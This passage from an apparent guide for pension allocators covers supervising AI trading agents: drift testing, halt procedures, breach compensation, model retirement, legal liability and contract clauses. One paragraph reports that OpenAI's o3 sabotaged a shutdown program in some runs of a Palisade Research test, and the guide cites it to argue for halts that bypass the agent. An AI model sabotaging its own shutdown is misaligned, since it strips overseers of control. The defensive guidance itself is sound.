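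Running an agent on a fixed set of test cases can reveal unannounced changes in its behavior. Suppose the invented account's manager runs the same 60 cases every morning, and over many earlier runs the approved agent bought in about 30 of them. With only chance variation, the number would usually fall between 22 and 38. If the agent buys in 45, the manager should block new orders before the market opens and find out why. A single morning's run could miss a smaller shift, so the manager should also track the average over several weeks.

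An agent with a memory can change even if its model and code stay the same. Zhao and colleagues let agents store lessons for later decisions. Over the month, GPT-5.4 kept one lesson and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 93. Compared with matching agents without memory, returns ranged from 6.5 percentage points lower for Qwen3-Max to 2.9 points higher for Grok 4.20. With only one account for each agent, these differences may be mostly due to chance, but they are a good reason to archive the memory and include it in the morning test.

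Splitting the work among several agents also deserves re-approval. When Zhao and colleagues split the work this way, three of four models earned more than they had alone, but all four had larger maximum drawdowns. A manager who reported only the higher returns would leave out the change in risk.

These precautions don't help if staff can alter the live system without permission. The quantitative firm Two Sigma stored the parameters of its trading models, the numbers that shape their forecasts, where researchers could change them without approval. According to the regulator's January 2025 order, employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not fix it until August 2023. Two Sigma and its affiliate settled without admitting or denying the findings, Investment Executive reported.

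The SEC later sued the researcher, Jian Wu. Its *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he secretly changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023, a period of 21 months. The CFA Institute's post gives the period as nearly four years. Wu allegedly received millions of dollars in pay by claiming that his models produced unique forecasts, when they had come to copy those of other Two Sigma models. The SEC says the harm to certain clients was at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. Prosecutors announced criminal charges on the same day.

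The alleged changes altered the amounts, concentrations and frequencies of Two Sigma's trades, all of which an allocator can measure from a custodian's records. The copied forecasts might also have been detectable as rising correlations between models that were supposed to be independent. As a more direct safeguard, the manager can record a digital fingerprint of every approved prompt, parameter file and program. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and the code changes if anyone edits the file. Software that the researchers do not control then recalculates the fingerprints each morning and blocks trading if any differ. The fingerprints cannot cover a model that runs on a provider's computers, so the manager needs the daily test cases too.

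### Responding to a breach

Suppose the example account's pre-trade check uses an old list of holdings and lets through an order that it should have reduced. The agent ends up with 28,500 shares at $200, or 5.7% of the account, which is above the limit of 25,000 shares. The manager finds the error two days later, when the price is $190.

1. **Classify.** A trade caused the excess, so this is an active breach. The manager confirms it against the custodian's records before trading, in case the breach is imaginary.
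2. **Notify.** The manager tells the allocator the same day what happened, how large the excess is and whether other clients' accounts have the same problem. It need not know the cause yet.
3. **Correct.** The manager blocks further purchases of the stock and sells the excess. The price has fallen, so selling about 2,260 shares would bring the holding back to 5%. Reversing the forbidden part of the purchase would take 3,500. The mandate should specify which is required.
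4. **Compensate.** The 3,500 excess shares have lost $35,000. If the benchmark rose 1% over the two days, the same $700,000 would have earned $7,000 there, which brings the shortfall to $42,000.

The mandate must specify in advance which of the two loss figures applies and who pays the trading costs. It must also cover gains. If the price had risen to $210, the $35,000 profit would usually stay in the account. The manager should not be able to subtract that profit from the loss on a later breach, since that would let it be careless after a lucky one. The law on compensation is a separate matter, but a formula in the mandate can settle most small cases without lawyers.

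A passive breach needs the same notice, and either kind of breach should stay open in the manager's records until someone has found and fixed the cause. In this example, selling the shares corrects the position, but the check would still use outdated holdings.

### Three ways to halt an agent

A halt can block all orders, allow only those that reduce risk, or close every position. The invented account has $100 million in long positions and $50 million in short positions, for a gross exposure of 150%.

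| Halt | Immediate cost | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Block all orders | None | The positions keep gaining and losing value with nobody adjusting them |
| Allow only risk-reducing orders | The cost of whatever trades | A faulty agent may sell the wrong holdings or accept bad prices |
| Close everything | $300,000, at 0.2% of $150 million | The account pays even if the alarm was false |

The $300,000 excludes market impact, the effect of the account's own orders on prices. If the account held 30 positions of $5 million, each in a stock that trades $500 million a day, market impact would add about $10,000 per position by Wang's estimate, or $300,000 in total. Rebuilding the portfolio would cost roughly the same again, so a false alarm could cost $1.2 million.

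Blocking all orders is usually the best first step because it is quick, cheap and easy to reverse, but it leaves the account exposed. The account's one-day 99% VaR is $1.76 million, so waiting a day for a diagnosis is reasonable, but waiting two weeks may not be. The block must cancel orders already at the broker, or they could fill after everyone thinks trading has stopped.

Allowing only risk-reducing orders suits a longer halt. If the agent itself may be at fault, a person should choose the orders and independent software should confirm that each one lowers the account's risk. Closing all positions makes sense when the positions themselves are the problem, for example if the agent built them from false data or they could lose more than the allocator can afford. Staff should then close long and short positions at the same pace, so the account is not left with unhedged shorts partway through.

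### Who may halt the agent, and how to rehearse it

Several named people, including members of the manager's portfolio, risk and operations staff, should each be able to block orders without asking anyone else. A mistaken block costs little compared with what could be lost while someone looks for a second approver. Closing every position is expensive, so it should require two people's approval unless losses have passed an agreed level. Restarting the agent should also require two approvals, one from the manager's risk staff and one from the allocator.

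The allocator needs its own way to stop trading in case the manager is unreachable or is causing the problem. It can arrange in advance for the broker to refuse new orders when a named person at the allocator calls. Telling the custodian to ignore the manager is a poor substitute, because the custodian acts only after a trade is made, and the account may be left with trades it has agreed to but cannot settle.

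Stopping an agent must not depend on its cooperation. In a 2025 test unrelated to trading, Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, told models to allow themselves to be shut down partway through a series of maths problems. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs. A manager can avoid this problem by revoking the order software's access to the broker instead of telling the agent to stop.

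Some halts should be automatic. Software can block orders within milliseconds when the manager's and custodian's records of holdings disagree, prices are stale, a fingerprint has changed or the agent exceeds its order rate limit. Knight Capital's collapse shows that a person may be of little use at that speed.

The EU's RTS 6 requires trading firms to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once in an emergency. To find out whether a manager can really do so, the allocator can ask for a drill each quarter:

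1. The manager places a small order at a price far from the market, so that it will not fill.
2. Without warning, the allocator calls the first person on the halt list. In some drills that person is deliberately unavailable.
3. Someone blocks the agent and cancels the order.
4. The broker confirms the time of the cancellation and refuses a new test order.
5. Staff restart the agent using the full procedure, including both signatures.

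The drill should measure the time from the call to the broker's confirmation. The invented account's speed limit of $2 million a minute was based on a 15-minute halt. If the drill takes 22 minutes, an agent trading at that limit could add $44 million of new exposure instead of $30 million. To stay within $30 million, the manager has to speed up the halt or lower the limit to about $1.4 million a minute.

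### Losing the model

An agent can also stop because its model's provider retires the model or cuts off access to it, sometimes with little notice. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, about six months after announcing the date. But in June 2025 it cut off most of the direct access to Claude models that the coding company Windsurf had been buying, with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf's chief executive.

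A provider could also suspend a model's use of tools, perhaps after a security incident, while keeping the model running. The agent could then still write about markets but could not fetch prices or submit orders. Staff might be tempted to paste data into the model and type its recommendations into the order system. The mandate should require approval for this workaround, because it would in effect create a new, untested agent and add the risk of copying errors.

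The plan for losing a model must work without any model. On the first day, the manager blocks new orders, tells the allocator and puts a named person in charge of the existing positions. That person needs a current list of holdings, hedges and open orders, with the reason for each position and the agent's conditions for selling it. The manager should save this list every day outside the provider's systems. Once the model is lost, people may reduce risk within the mandate but may not open new positions, unless the allocator hired them to pick stocks.

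A second model from another provider can shorten the interruption if it has already passed the test cases. The manager should repeat those tests whenever it changes the agent's prompts or tools, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another. Even with a tested backup, the invented account would restart at the $30 million stage. The manager can remove the risk of a provider withdrawing the model by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own computers, but it then has to maintain the model and may have to accept weaker performance.

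The allocator also needs a deadline. For example, if the agent has not returned after 20 trading days, the manager could sell the positions over the next ten. At full exposure, the manager would sell $15 million a day from the hypothetical account, which would move prices much less than closing everything in one afternoon.

An allocator with several managers should ask each one which provider its agent depends on. If four agents use the same provider, one suspension could halt them all on the same day, and their managers might then all start selling similar stocks. The allocator can stagger the deadlines so that the accounts do not all sell in the same fortnight.

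## Who answers for an agent's trades

An allocator cannot sue an agent that breaks its mandate, because an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot own money, sign a contract or be a defendant in court. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that issues non-binding statements on English law, has taken this view, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal similarly rejected the suggestion that a chatbot on Air Canada's website was a separate legal entity, and made the airline pay for the wrong information about fares it had given a passenger, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025).

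Responsibility stays with the people and firms around the agent, but the allocator may find it harder to prove than with a human trader. Under vicarious liability, English law usually makes an employer pay for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Enyo Law reports that this rule does not extend to the failures of an AI system. If a manager's agent makes a careless trade, the allocator therefore has to show that the manager itself was careless, perhaps in testing the agent, or that it breached the contract. This makes the wording of the contract more important than it would be with a human trader.

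### What the manager owes

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes a manager a fiduciary, who must put the client's interests first. The SEC's 2019 interpretation of the Act divides this obligation into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care includes giving advice that suits the client's objectives and monitoring the account. According to Venable's *Artificial Intelligence in Investment Management*, a manager that relies on AI must also understand how the system works, test its assumptions and keep records of its reviews. The duty of loyalty requires the manager to disclose conflicts of interest and not to favour itself. A manager would breach this duty by secretly instructing an agent to prefer the firm's own funds.

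The Investment Advisers Act gives an allocator only limited ways to recover its money. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a client can use the Act to cancel an unlawful contract and recover fees, but not to claim damages. The SEC can punish the manager and make it repay clients, but an allocator that sues for damages needs a claim under the contract, state law or pension law.

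In the EU, the MiFID II directive covers investment firms, while the UCITS and AIFM directives cover managers of pooled funds, as Kurz and Magg set out. Article 54 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which fills in the details of MiFID II, requires a firm to check that its portfolio decisions suit the client and states that using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for this check. The UK kept the rule when it left the EU. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU manager also remains fully responsible for its regulatory duties when it buys technology from outside suppliers.

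### What the trustees owe

Trustees can delegate investment decisions, but they must choose the manager carefully and monitor its work. In the United States, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) covers most private-sector pension plans. It requires trustees and managers to act with the care of a prudent person familiar with such matters and to follow the plan's governing documents. If the plan properly appoints an investment manager, ERISA generally protects the trustees from liability for the manager's acts. The manager must be a registered adviser, a bank or an insurer that accepts fiduciary status in writing, so a plan cannot appoint an AI agent as its manager.

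The protection does not cover the trustees' own carelessness. In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that trustees have a continuing duty to monitor investments and remove imprudent ones. Courts look mainly at how trustees made their decisions, so a good process can defeat a claim even after poor returns. When an employee sued Goldman Sachs over underperforming funds in the bank's own retirement plan, the judge ruled for Goldman. According to PLANADVISER, he noted that the plan had asked its adviser for alternatives and then removed the funds.

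In the UK, section 34 of the Pensions Act 1995 protects pension trustees who take reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that the manager has suitable knowledge and experience and is working competently. When the manager uses an agent, trustees should ask whether the manager's staff know how to run one, since experience in picking stocks does not qualify them to supervise a language model. ERISA does not apply to US endowments, but most states have adopted a model law that imposes similar duties to select and review a manager with care.

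### Who pays for a $2 million breach

Suppose the agent in the invented $100 million account breaks the mandate by buying $5 million of shares in a biotechnology company outside the S&P 500. The company's drug fails a trial, the shares fall 40%, and the account loses $2 million before the manager sells. The manager charges a yearly fee of 0.5%, or $500,000.

Most management agreements make the manager liable for negligence, fraud and deliberate breaches. Some, especially those for US hedge funds, make the manager liable for negligence only if it is gross, which roughly means reckless. The table compares two reasons the pre-trade check might have let the order through.

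| What the contract provides | A staff member added the company to the permitted list by mistake, and nobody reviewed it | A reputable data supplier wrongly listed the company in the index |
|---|---|---|
| The manager pays for every active breach | $2 million | $2 million |
| The manager pays only for negligence | Probably $2 million | Probably nothing |
| The manager pays only for gross negligence | Probably nothing | Nothing |
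| The manager pays for negligence, up to one year's fees | Probably $500,000 | Probably nothing |

The allocator loses the same $2 million in every case. Under a negligence standard, it would also have to prove what went wrong, and most of the evidence is in the manager's logs. Under a promise to pay for every active breach, the allocator needs to prove only the forbidden purchase and the loss.

The law invalidates some limits on liability. ERISA voids any contract term that relieves a fiduciary of its duties under the statute. Section 33 of the UK's Pensions Act prevents a pension scheme's trustees, or a manager they delegate to under section 34, from excluding or restricting liability for carelessness in investing. A liability cap of one year's fees might therefore fail against a pension fund but hold against a family office. The Advisers Act also voids waivers of its protections, but whether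 a particular limit counts as a waiver depends on its wording and the client's sophistication.

The trustees could share the blame. Suppose the account had lost only $300,000 when the custodian's first daily report listed the forbidden shares, and the other $1.7 million was lost over the next three weeks, when nobody at the allocator opened the reports. The manager is still the obvious party to pay, but beneficiaries could argue that the trustees failed to monitor it. The manager might also argue that the allocator should bear some of the later loss, so an allocator that receives daily reports needs someone to read them.

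The broker and custodian would probably owe nothing, because neither the market-access rules nor their own contracts normally make them enforce the mandate.

### What the manager can recover from its suppliers

A manager that pays the $2 million will have trouble recovering it from its model's provider. In their standard business terms, providers commonly disclaim any promise that the output is accurate, tell customers to check it, and cap their own liability at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a manager that pays the provider $300,000 a year could recover no more than that and would bear at least $1.7 million itself.

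A negligence claim would also be difficult. According to Enyo Law, the Taskforce expects that courts will often hold careless users of AI and developers of narrowly targeted applications liable for foreseeable harm. It thinks developers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable for unforeseeable uses. A manager would therefore have a better claim against a company that sold it a finished trading agent than against the developer of the agent's underlying language model.

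If an outsider deceives the agent, for example with a forged merger announcement, the manager could try to sue for fraud. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* discusses an English case brought by Denmark's tax authority and concludes that a firm must be able to show how its automated system relied on the false statement. A manager that cannot explain why its agent made the trade may therefore lose the claim.

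### Tyndaris and the $20.5 million stop-loss

Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019) uses court filings to reconstruct the dispute behind the first known lawsuit over investment losses from an autonomous trading system. Over lunch in Dubai in March 2017, Raffaele Costa of Tyndaris, a Monaco-based manager with a London business, described a fund run entirely by AI to Samathur Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong investor. Li's company, MMWWVWM Limited (VWM), later hired Tyndaris to run an account using K1, a system that searched news and social media for signs of investor sentiment. K1 made at most one trade each morning, so it was much simpler than today's agents.

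Trading started in December 2017. The account eventually had $2.5 billion of exposure, supported by $250 million of Li's cash and borrowing from Citigroup. On 14 February 2018, K1 ordered $1.5 billion of S&P 500 futures. US inflation figures then came in higher than expected, the market fell, and a stop-loss order closed the position after a 1.4% drop. The account lost $20.5 million in a day, about 8% of Li's cash. The index recovered within hours.

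VWM suspended trading after losing about $22 million in total. Tyndaris sued it for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for its losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented K1. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), by lawyers who reviewed the pleadings, lists issues in the case, including how K1 worked, how Tyndaris had tested it, and whether Tyndaris had acted as a prudent professional manager.

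The two sides disagreed about what Costa had told Li:

| Subject | Li's account | Reply from Tyndaris or the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-losses | K1 would set them each day, using deep learning | Costa said he had told Li that people would set them |
| Timing | K1 would trade at the best times during the day | Costa's lawyers said this was a later ambition |
| Expertise | K1's builders had worked on IBM's chess computer Deep Blue | The supplier's founder said none of his advisers had |

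The founder, Daniel Mattes of the Austrian company 42.cx, also told Bloomberg that K1 was never designed to set stop-losses, according to the article in Insurance Journal. He said K1 produced signals and Tyndaris decided how to act on them. If he was right, the decision that locked in most of the loss was made outside the AI system.

Li's lawyers called the 1.4% stop "crude and inappropriate", partly because the market rebounded. The rebound is a weak argument, since any stop looks bad when prices recover. The claim about what Costa had promised was stronger, because a court could have tested it against emails and presentations. The parties settled in May 2020, according to Collyer Bristow, so no court ruled on those issues.

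An allocator can avoid much of this argument by attaching a description of the agent to the contract, including which decisions software makes and which people make. Many agreements contain a clause stating that the client did not rely on anything outside the document, so an allocator that signs one may be unable to rely later on what the sales team told it.

### AXA Rosenberg and the hidden coding error

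The case of AXA Rosenberg, a Californian firm that managed money with quantitative models, shows how a software mistake can become fraud. In April 2007 the firm introduced an error into its code that disabled a key component for managing risk. Part of the program supplied some figures as decimals while another part expected percentages, so the model gave too little weight to risks that many stocks shared.

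According to the SEC (2011), senior staff learned of the error in June 2009, but the firm's co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, told others to keep quiet about it and not to fix it immediately. The firm's chief executive learned of it only in November, Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg pays $242m over quant coding cock-up and cover-up* reports. Meanwhile, the firm blamed market volatility for the model's poor results. The SEC found that the error affected more than 600 client portfolios and cost them about $217 million.

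In February 2011 three AXA Rosenberg companies agreed to repay the $217 million and pay a $25 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. They also had to hire an independent consultant with expertise in quantitative investing, according to PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Charges AXA Rosenberg Units with Securities Fraud*. Rosenberg later agreed to pay $2.5 million and accept a lifetime ban from the securities industry.

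The fraud charges concerned the concealment, so the case does not establish that every coding error breaches a manager's duties. A firm that found the same error and disclosed it at once might have owed its clients much less, or nothing if its contracts made it liable only for gross negligence. The repayment also depended on the SEC's involvement. An allocator that wants compensation for an honest error has to negotiate for it.

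Outsiders would have had trouble finding this error. The model ran with it for 26 months before senior staff learned of it, and volatile markets were a plausible explanation for poor results in 2008. An agent's manager could offer the same explanation for almost any bad quarter. The allocator therefore needs a right to hear about software errors even if it has seen no suspicious trades.

### Whether the EU AI Act treats portfolio management as high-risk

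The EU AI Act does not classify portfolio management as high-risk. Venable includes "portfolio decisioning" among the Act's high-risk uses, but Annex III, which lists those uses, does not mention it. Its two entries for private finance cover systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The Act's other route to high-risk status is for products covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices, and an investment agent is not one of these.

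The omission fits the Act's purpose, since the high-risk category is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A person refused a loan may be unable to buy a home, whereas a pension fund that hires an agent has chosen to take investment risk. A bank that uses one AI system both to assess borrowers and to manage portfolios would still have to meet the high-risk requirements for its lending.

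Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build systems on them, with some exceptions for open-source models. A manager can use that information when testing its agent, but the article does not make the provider pay for trading losses.

### What regulators say about agents

Most regulators apply existing rules to AI and add guidance about how firms should follow them. The table separates what binds firms from what does not.

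| Body | What binds firms | Guidance and proposals on AI |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | The Advisers Act and its rules, including a duty to have compliance procedures | In 2025 it withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive technology |
| FINRA | Its rules on how US brokers supervise their business | A 2024 notice explains that these rules also apply to generative AI |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Rules on clients' interests and the personal accountability of senior managers | In 2025 it said it did not plan extra rules for AI |
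| European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) | MiFID II and DORA, which national regulators enforce | A 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Singapore's securities laws and licence conditions | Guidelines proposed in 2025 on managing AI risk, including agents |
| International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) | Nothing, because it cannot bind firms | A 2026 toolkit for national regulators |

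ESMA expects institutions to "take full responsibility for the actions of AI systems they deploy", wording that Venable attributes to Reuters. ESMA's statement concerns services to retail investors, but MiFID II's duty to act in a client's best interests also covers institutional clients. MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but MAS can consider whether a firm follows them when assessing the firm's risk.

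IOSCO's toolkit, published on 25 May 2026, covers the full life of an AI system and expressly includes agents. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes it as "non-binding" and "non-prescriptive". IOSCO planned to look next at firms' governance, disclosure and record-keeping, and invited firms to describe their practices by 26 June, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026). An allocator can borrow questions from the toolkit, but managers are not required to follow it.

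US banking regulators have said their guidance on managing model risk "does not apply to generative or agentic AI", according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an unsigned survey of regulators' statements. The guidance is for banks, so the exclusion changes little for an independent manager. But some managers follow the guidance voluntarily, and an allocator that sees it in a manager's compliance manual should ask what covers the agent instead.

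### Whether existing duties are enough

Supporters of the current approach argue that general duties can adapt to new technology. The Taskforce concluded that existing English law can deal with harm from AI. A manager cannot delegate its responsibility to software, and Simmons & Simmons doubt that a court would soon accept a defence of "the computer did it". Under that defence, a manager would argue that an AI system's independent decision broke the link between the manager's conduct and the loss. Detailed rules can also become outdated. A law requiring a person to approve every trade might lead reviewers to approve everything and give clients a false sense of safety.

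Critics respond that general duties establish who is responsible but not how much care is enough. A court can judge a human stock picker against decades of professional practice, but hardly any practice exists for supervising agents. Under the UK's accountability regime, for instance, senior managers are judged on whether they took reasonable steps. Shaping Tomorrow reports that firms at Bank of England discussions in February 2026 said traditional validation of models "wouldn't be sustainable" as agents spread, and preferred testing and limits on outcomes. Those firms have an interest in lighter validation, but the difficulty they describe is real. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee had criticised UK regulators for waiting too long and asked the FCA for practical guidance.

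The law also sometimes depends on what a person knew or intended. In *B2C2 v Quoine*, a Singapore case about trades at mistaken prices, the judge considered the programmer's state of mind because the trading program was "largely deterministic". Simmons & Simmons note that the case leaves open how a court would treat a system that acts independently of its programmers. If a language model places an order that nobody at the firm foresaw, a court may learn very little from the programmer's intentions.

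Lawmakers have not filled these gaps. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove claims for harm caused by AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Large allocators can do without such a law if their contracts define the care required and the compensation owed. Retail customers cannot negotiate a broker's standard terms, so the case for specific rules is much stronger for them.

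### Clauses to seek

The allocator should add these terms to the limits, approvals, change controls and halt rights already in its mandate.

| Clause | Suggested term for the invented account |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | The manager answers for every order by its software as if an employee had placed it |
| Breach losses | The manager pays for every active breach, whether or not it was negligent |
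| Liability cap | No cap for fraud, deliberate breach or concealment, and a cap of $10 million for other active breaches |
| Description | The manager warrants a signed account of what the agent does, what staff do and how it was tested |
| Software errors | The manager reports any error that could affect trades within one business day, even if it has caused no loss |
| Evidence | The manager keeps inputs, outputs, orders and software versions for at least six years, and gives the allocator access after a breach |
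| Suppliers | The manager remains responsible for suppliers, and lists those the agent cannot run without |
| Insurance | The manager carries $10 million of professional indemnity cover that does not exclude AI |

The responsibility clause addresses the gap in vicarious liability. Under it, the manager could not avoid liability for a purchase by arguing that software made it, if the same purchase by a human trader would have been negligent. The logs need to be kept for at least six years, the usual deadline for contract claims in England and New York, because an error can remain hidden for years.

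A manager may refuse to pay for breaches it did not cause through negligence. The allocator could accept an exception for breaches caused by wrong data from a supplier both sides had approved, if the manager checked the data against a second source. In the biotechnology example, checking a second list of index members would probably have revealed the error before the trade.

The allocator should also read the firm's insurance policy before signing the contract, because a ten-person firm might be unable to pay $2 million on its own. Professional indemnity policies often exclude liability that a firm has accepted only by contract, which could include a promise to pay for breaches even when it was not negligent. Some insurers have also introduced exclusions for AI. The allocator should therefore ask the insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers the breach clause.
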